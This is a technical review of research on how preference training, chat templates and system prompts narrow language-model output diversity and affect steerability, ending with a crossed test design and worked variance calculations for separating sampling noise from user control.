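| 10 | 99.3% | 11% | over 99.9% |

A tester who samples only the neutral prompt would see the same spread in both cases and miss that the user has lost control in one and gained it in the other. With the one-sided reward, the user also loses control late. At β = 4, the default already leans heavily towards A, but most requests for B still succeed.

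In ordinary preference data, raters mark answers down for ignoring the request, which pushes a model towards following requests, but they also apply their own tastes in style and opinion to every answer. When Chang and colleagues rewarded a model only for getting close to the user's goal, its steering error fell.

### How much variety is lost, and when

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, provided early evidence that RLHF reduces variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording and in their embeddings. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, hardly changed.

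Kirk and colleagues also scored a set containing one summary of each post, and here variety fell only slightly. They interpret even this small drop as a sign of mode collapse, in which a model writes in one style whatever the input. But their two embedding scores also imply that the summaries came to differ more from post to post. For embeddings of equal length, one minus the average cosine similarity is a variance, so the score across posts is the sum of the spread within each post and the differences between posts. The spread within each post fell a lot, while the total fell only a little. The larger differences between posts don't show that the model became more steerable, because the posts were material to summarise, not instructions.

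However, they found no meaningful loss of diversity on general instruction-following tasks, possibly because their measures work best on short texts. They also found that a stronger KL penalty reduced diversity further, although according to the formula it should keep a model closer to its more varied starting point. The formula describes the ideal result of training, and real training runs may not reach it.

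*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much output diversity is lost at each stage of training. It used Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between answers. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

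| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss therefore came before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the training data. Two related models had written all the example answers for Think, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model, yet recovered a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left to lose. Comparisons of a base model with a finished one, such as the branching-factor results, can't show how much diversity each stage removed.

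The models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, Think's embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Telling Think to skip its reasoning reduced its accuracy on mathematics and programming but did not restore the lost diversity.

### The case for narrowing

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained, so nearly all the narrowing came from removing wrong programs. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On IFEval, the benchmark of requirements that a program can check, about 83% remained, so answers meeting the same requirement had become more alike in other ways.

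The models that lost variety performed better on other measures. Think met the IFEval requirements 79% of the time, compared with 49% for RL-Zero, which had kept nearly all its variety. On school-level mathematics problems, Think scored 93% and the RL-Zero versions scored 50% to 61%. A language model acting as judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more similar. Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF models did better than models with supervised fine-tuning alone, including on unfamiliar inputs, and Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models produce more distinct *valid* answers.

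A narrow default can also be deliberate. Dierking and colleagues accept one as a fallback when the model lacks context, as long as the user can override it, as in their recipe assistant example.

Narrowing does more harm when the favoured answer is wrong. On questions that invite a common misconception, all the Olmo models were less accurate when their most frequent answer out of 16 was used instead of a single answer. On questions about contested values, Think's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their diversity scores don't show which viewpoints disappeared, and a model could lose some viewpoints and still score high.

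### Steering with examples

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether post-training makes models worse at adapting to users. They define *in-context steerability* as the ability to use new information in the prompt to override the model's prior expectations and shift to a new distribution of outputs. In one task, the model reads a series of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicts that person's next answer. General knowledge helps only partly, because the model also has to infer this person's views.

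They collected more than 90 such tasks and compared pretrained models from three families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) with the instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. Each instruction-tuned model used whichever of three prompt formats suited it best. In 76 accuracy comparisons, instruction tuning significantly lowered the score in 35, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. (The published counts add up to one fewer than the total, here and in the next test.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what such models are trained for.

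The same method gave the opposite result on ordinary capability tasks. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons, fell in 2 and stayed about the same in 13. Instruction-tuned models can therefore still identify a task from examples, but they struggle when the examples conflict with what they would otherwise predict. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may make those predictions too strong for a few examples to overcome, or may focus too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, but they did not test either explanation.

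The size of the loss depends on the measure. On the five held-out multiple-choice datasets, average accuracy was almost the same for the pretrained models (42.6%) and the instruction-tuned ones (42.7%). But the geometric mean of the probability that the models assigned to the person's actual answer fell from about 21% to about 2% with instruction tuning, mostly because of Gemma and Qwen. The instruction-tuned models were far too confident when they were wrong. This matters much more for someone who samples many answers to represent a population than for someone who reads only the top answer.

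A second experiment measured coverage, the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 samples per task. The researchers wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. The table gives averages over the three families and includes Spectrum Tuning, their proposed remedy.

| Prompt | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
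| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

With three examples in the prompt, the pretrained models produced about twice as many usable answers as the instruction-tuned ones. When the prompt contained only a description, they produced half as many as the instruction-tuned models, because fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid. A user who has only an instruction to give may therefore be better off with an instruction-tuned model, even though its outputs vary less.

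Spectrum Tuning starts from the pretrained model and trains it on sequences that contain a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, in random order. The model learns only from the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first one, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits the description. As more outputs follow, it can improve its predictions by adjusting to them.

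On new tasks, the resulting models were usually as steerable by examples as the pretrained ones, and sometimes more so. They still had weaker general abilities than instruction-tuned models and often failed to follow precise requirements such as "In five words". The method therefore restores variety and responsiveness to examples, with some loss of adherence to instructions.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

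Commercial instruction tuning combines many datasets and goals, so these comparisons can't show which part of it causes the problem. Dierking and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment using 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural-value dimension. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty. The other five dimensions concern authority, individualism, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence.

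For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to favour one end and another copy to favour the other. They held back about half the questions, including all those about work and family, and measured three things on them:

- *Default*: the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt mentions neither.
- *Steerability*: the share on which it follows an instruction to take either side. It has to succeed in both directions.
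- *Recognition*: the share on which it can identify the answer that matches a description of each side. Again, it has to succeed in both directions.

The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Under supervised fine-tuning, the default changed first, with models choosing the trained side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability kept falling as training continued. For Llama, it dropped from 88% to 27% after 48 updates and to 0.9% by the end, while recognition fell from 76% to 11%. The final models chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. None of the training prompts told the model to take a side, so the models had extended the preference to a situation they had not trained on.

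Disagreement among raters only partly protected against narrowing. Under the strongest RLHF pressure, the trained side was still the default on 93% of questions when 25% of the training preferences favoured the other side, about the same as when preferences were unanimous. With a 55–45 split, it was the default on 70%.

The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language model rated Llama's answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the prompt asked for the side that training opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that almost never picked the opposing answer when given two options could still argue for it in prose, so the 0.9% figure overstates how much control an ordinary user would lose.

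With RLHF, steerability in multiple-choice tests fell faster when β was larger, as the formula would suggest. In free writing, steerability depended on the length of training rather than on β, and the models under the weakest pressure were among the least steerable at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so it's unclear how much of the difference between settings is due to chance.

To find out why steering failed, Dierking and colleagues tested whether the model could identify the answer that matched the requested view. A model that can identify that answer but doesn't give it is in effect refusing. On most questions where steering failed, the model couldn't identify the answer, and refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

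Briefly training the final Llama models on recognition questions alone raised recognition to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In free writing, the models became slightly easier to steer than they were before any of the training. However, the default weakened to 35% in one of the twelve models, and some models produced many malformed answers.

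This doesn't prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the models may have carried over what they learned from one to the other. A smaller experiment with political survey questions also fits the causal explanation less well, because one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

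### Telling a narrow default from lost control

The DPO experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model's default variance and its steerability can change independently. The default output distribution collapsed almost completely at every β that Dierking and colleagues tried, but steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest value, 0.5, and fell below 25% at the highest, 20. A tester who looked only at neutral prompts would have found little difference between these models. Recognition training is further evidence, since it restored steerability but left most of the default in place.

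The default score in these experiments counts the questions on which the trained side is more likely, so a model that gives that side a 51% probability on every question would score 100%. The score therefore doesn't quite measure spread across repeated samples. Showing how spread and steerability change together would require sampling the neutral prompts many times at each stage.

Olmo 3 allows a rough comparison of this kind because *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested models in that family with activation steering, which edits a model's internal state instead of its instructions. The table lists the steering scores from that paper, where higher is better, alongside the diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured.

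| Olmo 3 version | Diversity retained | Activation-steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 0.0 |
| Think, after SFT | 38% | 4.2 |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 1.2 |
| Think, final | 38% | 6.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 62% | 1.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 0.6 |
| Instruct, final | 34% | 0.3 |

The final Think and Instruct models have almost the same diversity, but their steering scores are 6.4 and 0.3. The base model is the most varied, yet this method can't steer it at all, possibly because it doesn't follow instructions well. DPO lowered the score in both versions, which somewhat supports the idea that preference training reduces control. But the test was small and used a different kind of steering from prompting, so the results could differ for prompts.

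Low variance across samples on neutral prompts is a warning sign, because the training that narrows a model's default outputs can also make it less steerable if it continues for long enough or doesn't account for what the user asked for. But low variance doesn't measure steerability, since models with equally narrow defaults can respond very differently when asked for something else.

High spread can also be misleading, especially if developers train for it directly. Lanchantin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave the name Astrid to more than 10% of the random characters it invented. They changed the answer pairs used in DPO so that good, rare answers were preferred over poor, common ones. The characters became more varied, but that isn't evidence that a user could get a particular name by asking.

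Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty, for departing from a chosen mix of viewpoints. In the two-answer example with β = 10 and a target of half A and half B, a penalty of weight 1 would hold A at 61% instead of 99.3%. The penalty changes only how often each viewpoint appears, not the relative probabilities of answers within a viewpoint. In practice, they applied the target to all relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Sampling any one of those questions repeatedly would then show almost no spread in viewpoint, although the answers were balanced overall.

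*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a method that produces variety only on request. It trains a model to answer under six numbered roles, with instructions as short as "You are role 3", and rewards each role for answers that pass a quality test and differ from the other roles' answers. Without a role number, the model is meant to behave as usual. When prompts included role numbers, 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" contained 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. Someone who sampled the model without role numbers would miss this extra range. The numbers have no fixed meaning, so a user who wants a particular shade, such as cobalt, can't tell which role to ask for.

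## How system prompts and chat templates change the measurements

An operator can use a system prompt to change a model's default behaviour without retraining it. The prompt can reduce the spread of the outputs, shift the typical output, or do both, so it is one of the conditions to hold constant when measuring spread.

A tester can't distinguish these effects by measuring under a single system prompt. Suppose an operator requests formal answers in the system prompt, and a tester samples a hundred responses to one user prompt and finds an average formality of 0.8 with a spread of 0.05. The table lists four ways the model might have behaved without the system prompt, all consistent with that result.

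| Average without the system prompt | Spread without the system prompt | What the system prompt did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | Reduced the spread |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | Shifted the typical output |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | Nothing |

A second measurement without the system prompt would distinguish the four cases. But a shift from 0.4 to 0.8 wouldn't prove that the operator controls formality, because the model might become formal whenever it receives any system prompt. To rule that out, the tester also needs to measure with a system prompt that requests casual answers.

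### The effect of the chat template

Even without a system prompt, the software normally wraps every message in a *chat template*, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the answer should begin. Developers train chat models on text in this layout. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the layout alone makes the outputs less varied.

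They sent the same requests to five small instruction-tuned models with and without the chat template, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. On six tasks, such as finishing a story, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. On three more open-ended requests, for news, travel tips and book recommendations, they collected 1,024 answers, labelled the topic, place or title in each, and calculated the entropy of the labels.

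Answers varied more without the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B, removing it doubled the distance between endings to the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. In one test that asked for random news, nearly all the headlines were about science with the template, but without it they also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics. The entropy figures are harder to interpret because most of the travel and book values are above 1, the maximum possible under the printed formula.

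With the template, token entropy over the first 50 tokens was also lower, and raising the temperature added less variety. To find out which part of the template mattered, the researchers first replaced its markers with meaningless ones, then used only the words "user" and "assistant". Variety recovered fully only when they removed the dialogue layout. Other researchers have found the same effect. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports lower diversity with a conversation template than with plain text for the model to continue, and *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that fourteen models without templates compared time to mirrors, architects and currency as well as rivers.

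Removing the template can also make a model worse at following instructions. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template and tested it both with and without one. Without the template, its answers were more diverse on seven of the nine tasks, but its score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable requirements, fell from 30.9% to 16.5%. They then trained another copy on the same data without a template. Tested without a template, this copy scored 31.4% on IFEval and gave more diverse answers than the templated model on eight of the nine tasks.

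The fall in adherence therefore came from testing the model in a format it hadn't trained on, not from the extra variety. This counts against a strict version of the predictability reading, since two models with different spreads on open tasks followed precise requirements equally well. The result comes from one small model, though, and findings on how the template affects quality conflict. *Mind the Gap* found that the template lowered quality, whereas a reward model used by Yun and colleagues scored the templated answers higher.

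### Asking for variety

Asking for varied answers in the system prompt only marginally increased the number of distinct answers when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Their prompt called the model "a producer of unique answers" and told it to give each user a novel one, and they sampled eight answers to each of 100 prompts. Paraphrasing the user's request for each sample also had little effect. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one produced about as much variety as eight human writers.

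The system prompt might fail because the model generates each sample separately, with no record of what it told the previous user. If asked for an unusual metaphor, it could switch from the river to the same thief in every sample, which would change the typical output without increasing the spread. This may have happened when Yun and colleagues asked a templated Llama model to be creative. The entropy of its book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95, which is consistent with the model settling on a new favourite. On most other tasks, variety rose but stayed below the level without a template.

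Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave seven models from different developers a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork. They compared four system prompts and used responses from 102 people as a reference. Both scores in the table are embedding distances. Originality is the distance between an object and its suggested uses, and variability is the distance between lists from different models or from different people.

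| System prompt | Originality | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Creative, imaginative assistant | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| The same, plus a $200 reward for the top score | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Unoriginal, bland robot | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| People | 0.695 | 0.738 |

The researchers call the gains slight, but the strongest prompt closed about 42% of the gap in variability between models and people. Originality moved in the requested direction each time, while variability rose even under instructions to give bland answers. Variability here measures how much models differ from one another, not the spread of one model's samples. If a prompt made each model give its own odd list every time, the score would rise even though no model had become less repetitive.

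In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the critique of the Hivemind study discussed earlier, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a more reliable effect. They tried five versions of their request, all in the user prompt. One just added the word "creative" to the request for a metaphor, another gave the model the persona of a poet who avoids clichés, and a third told it to work out what most models would write and do something else. They sampled 50 answers from each of 15 models on twelve topics.

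Each of the five versions produced more varied answers than the plain request in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics, embedding measures and ways of grouping the answers. With the poet persona, the effective number of independent directions in which one model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The poet persona also produced the shortest answers, so greater length can't explain the increase.

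When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, however, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but this fall is also uncertain, because the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, to around 40%.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Zhang and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure. Zhang and colleagues found little change when they counted distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found little when they counted ideas. Embeddings also reflect changes in vocabulary and sentence structure, which a request for startling imagery is likely to produce. The two studies also used different models and tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

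### Mixing several system prompts

An operator can also write several system prompts and pick one at random for each answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, split the resulting diversity into parts. With K prompts, the average difference between two answers to the same request is

D = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the average difference between an answer written under prompt i and one written under prompt j. With ten prompts, ten of the hundred terms compare answers under the same prompt and ninety compare answers under different ones. Adding a prompt that makes the model write much the same things as before adds almost nothing. The researchers therefore searched for prompts whose outputs differed most from those of the prompts already chosen, and rejected any that produced poor answers.

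On mathematics problems, the embedding diversity of 20 answers rose from 0.071 with one of these prompts to 0.101 with ten. Across three models and four sets of tasks, a judge model rated the answers 3.43 out of 5 for diversity, up from 1.92 with ordinary sampling, and 3.30 for quality, down from 3.72. Jang and colleagues saw the same dependence on behaviour in their survey simulation. Varying the prompt brought the answers closer to the real survey only on questions where it raised the entropy of repeated answers, and meaningless changes to the prompt barely raised that entropy.

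This variation counts as spread only if the observer doesn't know which system prompt was active. Suppose an operator picks one of four system prompts at random for each story, and each prompt sets the story in a different season. A user who can't see the prompts would measure 2 bits of spread in the season and conclude that the model chooses at random. The operator, who knows which prompt was active, would measure no spread within each prompt and 2 bits of mutual information between prompt and season.

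In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a system prompt matters on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark they wrote three system prompts: an original, a paraphrase of it, and one for a different task in the same field. Four commercial models answered 250 questions three times under each prompt at temperature 0.7. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance on average. The share was 1.7% on MMLU (exam questions) and 42.9% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers suggest that most exam questions have one standard answer whatever the prompt, while the written working for a mathematics problem can take many forms.

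These percentages describe the variance of similarity scores between embedded answers, and they depend on the three prompts chosen, one of which was meant to change nothing. They also average over many properties of the text, which can hide large differences between those properties. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, for example, user prompts affected originality far more than they affected the number of ideas. A prompt can also have a large effect without having the effect the operator wanted.

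### Personas that don't take hold

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* reports several cases in which a system prompt failed to produce the behavior it described. In one, the researchers told models to solve school mathematics problems as either a strong or a weak student. A model that followed the prompt would get far fewer answers right as the weak student. The paper also reports results after the researchers amplified the system prompt's influence.

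| Model | Strong student | Weak student | Strong student, amplified | Weak student, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 75.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.0% | 94.5% | 83.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 43.0% | 65.5% | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 89.0% | 19.0% | 81.5% | 10.5% |

All these runs used temperature zero, so each model's outputs would have varied very little if a prompt were repeated. Yet changing the persona lowered accuracy by 70 points in Olmo and by half a point in the largest Qwen model. Output variance at temperature zero therefore doesn't measure this difference between the models.

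The amplification works on the token scores. At each step, the software computes the scores twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant", and then uses

amplified score = score with system prompt + α × (score with system prompt − score with default)

Suppose a model is choosing between a right and a wrong answer, and the weak-student prompt raises the probability of the wrong one from 2% to 20%. At temperature zero, the model still gives the right answer every time. With α = 1, the wrong answer's probability becomes 75%, and with α = 2, the setting in the table, it becomes 97%. A system prompt can therefore strongly change the probabilities without changing the output at temperature zero. A tester could detect the change by sampling at a higher temperature or reading the probabilities.

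Amplification also made every model worse at playing the strong student. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to answer questions in one field only, amplification at α = 2 raised its refusal rate for irrelevant questions from 18% to 81% but cut its acceptance rate for relevant ones from 99% to 44%.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

So far, one party has given the instructions, but in a deployed product the operator and the user may want different things. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ordinary instruction following from *instruction hierarchy*, which determines whose instruction prevails when they conflict. Developers usually want the system prompt to prevail, partly so that users can't talk a model out of its safety rules.

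When the system prompt and the user prompt conflict, low spread may mean that one has full control over the output and the other has none. Suppose each prompt requests one of the four seasons, chosen independently and at random. The table shows four imaginary models, with all quantities in bits.

| Imaginary model | Spread with both prompts fixed | Information between system prompt and season | Information between user prompt and season |
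|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Follows the user | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Follows either at random | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always writes about winter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four models have no spread in their outputs, but the operator controls the first, the user controls the second, and nobody controls the third. Unless a steerability score specifies whose control it measures, the first model could score as perfectly steerable or not steerable at all.

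*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, word choice and style, which a program can check. Some models favored the system prompt, others favored the user, and in others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size. Llama 3.1 8B usually sided with the user, and on the four conflicts studied most closely, it obeyed the system prompt only 13.2% of the time. The researchers could still predict from its internal state which side would win, and by editing that state they raised the figure to 53.0%.

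A test of conflicts between the system prompt and the user also has to allow for responses that fully follow neither. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which builds on a 2025 benchmark called IHEval, reports separate rates for obeying the system prompt, obeying the user, refusing, and attempting a mixture. A model that refused every conflicting request would vary very little across samples but follow neither instruction.

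Using a language model to score the answers introduces another error. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models tend to prefer answers that follow the user and violate the system prompt. On examples from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing at picking the answer that respected the intended priority. Such a judge would give higher adherence scores to answers that follow the user, even when the test was meant to measure the operator's control.

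### Prompts the tester can't see

Testers don't always know which instructions a model has received. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, Qwen's template automatically added a system prompt containing "You are a helpful assistant", while Llama's template added none. A tester who used both standard templates and wrote no system prompt would have compared the models under different conditions. Removing Qwen's template also removed that instruction, so Qwen's results without the template reflect both changes.

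Anyone can read a downloadable model's template and publish it with the results. Hosted products are harder to check because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a provider can set a system prompt or rewrite the user's request without the user doing anything. The effect of a hidden prompt looks like a change in the model if the provider changes the prompt between two tests, and like sampling noise if the prompt varies from one request to the next.

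Even one hidden sentence can change the results. Chen, Gao and colleagues tried to recognise a copied system prompt from a model's answers alone. On a task with short answers about whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 0.978, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a sentence that requested a formal academic tone lowered the score to 0.547. On MMLU, the same sentence made almost no difference.

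## A test that separates sampling noise from control

To find out whether users control an attribute, a tester has to vary the instruction and repeat each version many times. The tester can then measure both the spread within each version and the shift between versions. A *crossed* design combines every target with every wording, temperature and system prompt. If a tester requested casual stories in one wording and formal stories in another, they couldn't tell whether the target or the wording caused a difference.

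### The design

For story formality on a scale from 0 to 1, the steps are:

1. Choose the attribute and check the scorer against human ratings.
2. Choose targets across the whole range, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
3. Write several wordings of the request, such as four, and use each one with every target.
4. Send each request several times, such as ten, in separate conversations and in random order.
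5. Send a neutral prompt that asks for a story without mentioning formality, also in four wordings and ten times each.
6. Repeat everything at a second temperature and with a second system prompt.

This produces 240 stories for each combination of temperature and system prompt, or 960 in total. The order is random so that if a provider updates the model partway through, the update shouldn't affect one target more than another.

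Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to refine a scoring prompt on one set of human-coded texts, then confirm it on another. Scoring the same story several times shows how much of the apparent spread comes from the scorer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in an average safety rating to differences between three judge models and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt.

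The wordings have to request the same thing. Messing requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. "Very casual" is a poor substitute for "0.2" because a model could reasonably take it to mean 0.1. Even a close paraphrase can make results less reliable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* at first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused the original survey question about God's importance. The new wording gave the least reliable results of the paper's ten questions, and restoring the original reduced the problem.

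The neutral prompt is used to measure the model's default. A model that always writes at 0.6 will seem to follow a request for 0.6, but its output under the neutral prompt shows that it would have written at 0.6 anyway. Miehling and colleagues include this comparison in their steerability index for the same reason.

Messing treats temperature like the dose of a drug, which the researcher sets, and treats wordings as a random sample of the many that people might use. On that view, the tester should report results for each temperature separately but average over wordings. The tester should also report results separately for each system prompt that an operator has chosen deliberately.

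The number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to measure. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from n samples has a typical error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 41% for four samples, 24% for ten and 10% for fifty. Pooling the 20 combinations of target and wording, with ten samples each, reduces the error to about 5% if their spreads are similar. Haase and colleagues found that average originality settled quickly, but recommend at least 50 samples for measuring the width of a distribution or the rate of exceptional answers.

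Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out which factors vary most before spending the rest of the budget. In the safety test, using three prompts and three judges without repeats cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual design. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. But these figures concern the precision of an average, and a test that measures spread still needs the repeats.

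### Two models, twelve stories each

A small invented example with one wording, three targets and four stories per target shows the calculation.

| Requested formality | Model A's stories | Average | Model B's stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | .58, .60, .62, .60 | .600 | .15, .25, .30, .20 | .225 |
| 0.5 | .60, .61, .59, .60 | .600 | .40, .55, .50, .60 | .513 |
| 0.8 | .62, .60, .64, .62 | .620 | .70, .85, .80, .75 | .775 |

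The spread comes from the differences between each story and the average for its own instruction. For model A, the squares of these differences add up to 0.0018. Dividing by 9 (twelve stories minus the three averages estimated from them) gives a variance of 0.0002, whose square root, the standard deviation, is 0.014. The same steps give 0.072 for model B.

The movement comes from the differences between the three averages. Their variance for model A, dividing by 2 because there are three of them, is 0.000133. But an average of four stories still contains a quarter of the sampling variance, here 0.0002/4 = 0.00005, so averages would differ slightly even if the model ignored its instructions. Subtracting this leaves 0.000083. The instructions' share of the variance is therefore

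0.000083 / (0.000083 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.29

For model B, the variance of the averages is 0.0757, the sampling contribution is 0.0013, and the share is 0.0744/(0.0744 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.93.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within an instruction | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| Instructions' share of the variance | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Slope of actual on requested formality | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Average distance from the target | 0.23 | 0.05 |

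Model B has five times the spread of model A and is far more steerable. A buyer who ranked the two by consistency would pick model A, which writes at about 0.6 whatever the request. Model A's average miss across these three targets is larger than the 0.20 that a model would get by always writing at exactly 0.5.

Even model A's share of 0.29 may be due to chance. If its instructions had no effect and the scores followed a bell curve, averages at least this far apart would occur about 12% of the time. For model B, the corresponding chance is less than one in 100,000.

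The slope shows the direction of the response, which the share doesn't. If model B swapped its casual and formal stories, its share would still be 0.93, but its slope would be −0.92. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) uses this kind of slope to test sliders for attributes such as enthusiasm, fitting a line to the judged score at intensity levels from 1 to 7.

### Estimates from few samples

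With several wordings, a tester can fit the same kind of statistical model as Haase and colleagues did, with the target and the wording in place of the language model and the prompt. The combination variance then measures how much a target's effect depends on the wording. If W is the number of wordings and K the number of samples of each,

movement = variance of the target averages − combination variance/W − sampling variance/(W × K)

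Mixed-model software estimates all the parts together. For pass-or-fail scores, *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a generalized version of these models. This version needs more assumptions than simple averages, but it gives evaluators ways to check some of them.

Without the subtraction, model A's share would have been 0.40 instead of 0.29. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the same correction on mathematics problems, using five answers per problem from each of two models to estimate how much the true difference between the models varied from problem to problem. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 problems. Adding problems didn't help, because sampling noise inflated the estimate by the same proportion regardless of the number of problems. When the true movement is close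 to zero, the corrected estimate can be negative, which means the test detected no movement.

A *bootstrap* gives an interval for any of these results. The tester draws a new set of stories at random from the existing ones in each combination of target and wording, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Haase and colleagues calculated their intervals this way. The method works poorly with very few samples. With four per combination, the sampling variance of the redrawn stories is on average a quarter too low.

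This interval also covers only the wordings in the test. To generalise to other wordings, the tester has to redraw whole wordings along with their stories. Lin warns that treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent evidence makes results look more certain than they are. A test with a thousand stories from four wordings still has only four wordings to generalise from. With so few, Lin recommends checking how much the conclusion depends on the method of analysis.

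Attributes without a meaningful average, such as the season of a story, call for entropy, which small samples tend to underestimate because they miss rare outcomes and exaggerate chance imbalances. The *Miller–Madow correction* adds back the approximate shortfall. In bits, as *Bias in O-Information Estimation* gives it, this is

(number of categories − 1) / (2 × number of samples × ln 2)

If a model picks one of four seasons at random, the true entropy is 2 bits, but ten stories give an average estimate of about 1.75. The correction adds 0.22, bringing the average to 1.97.

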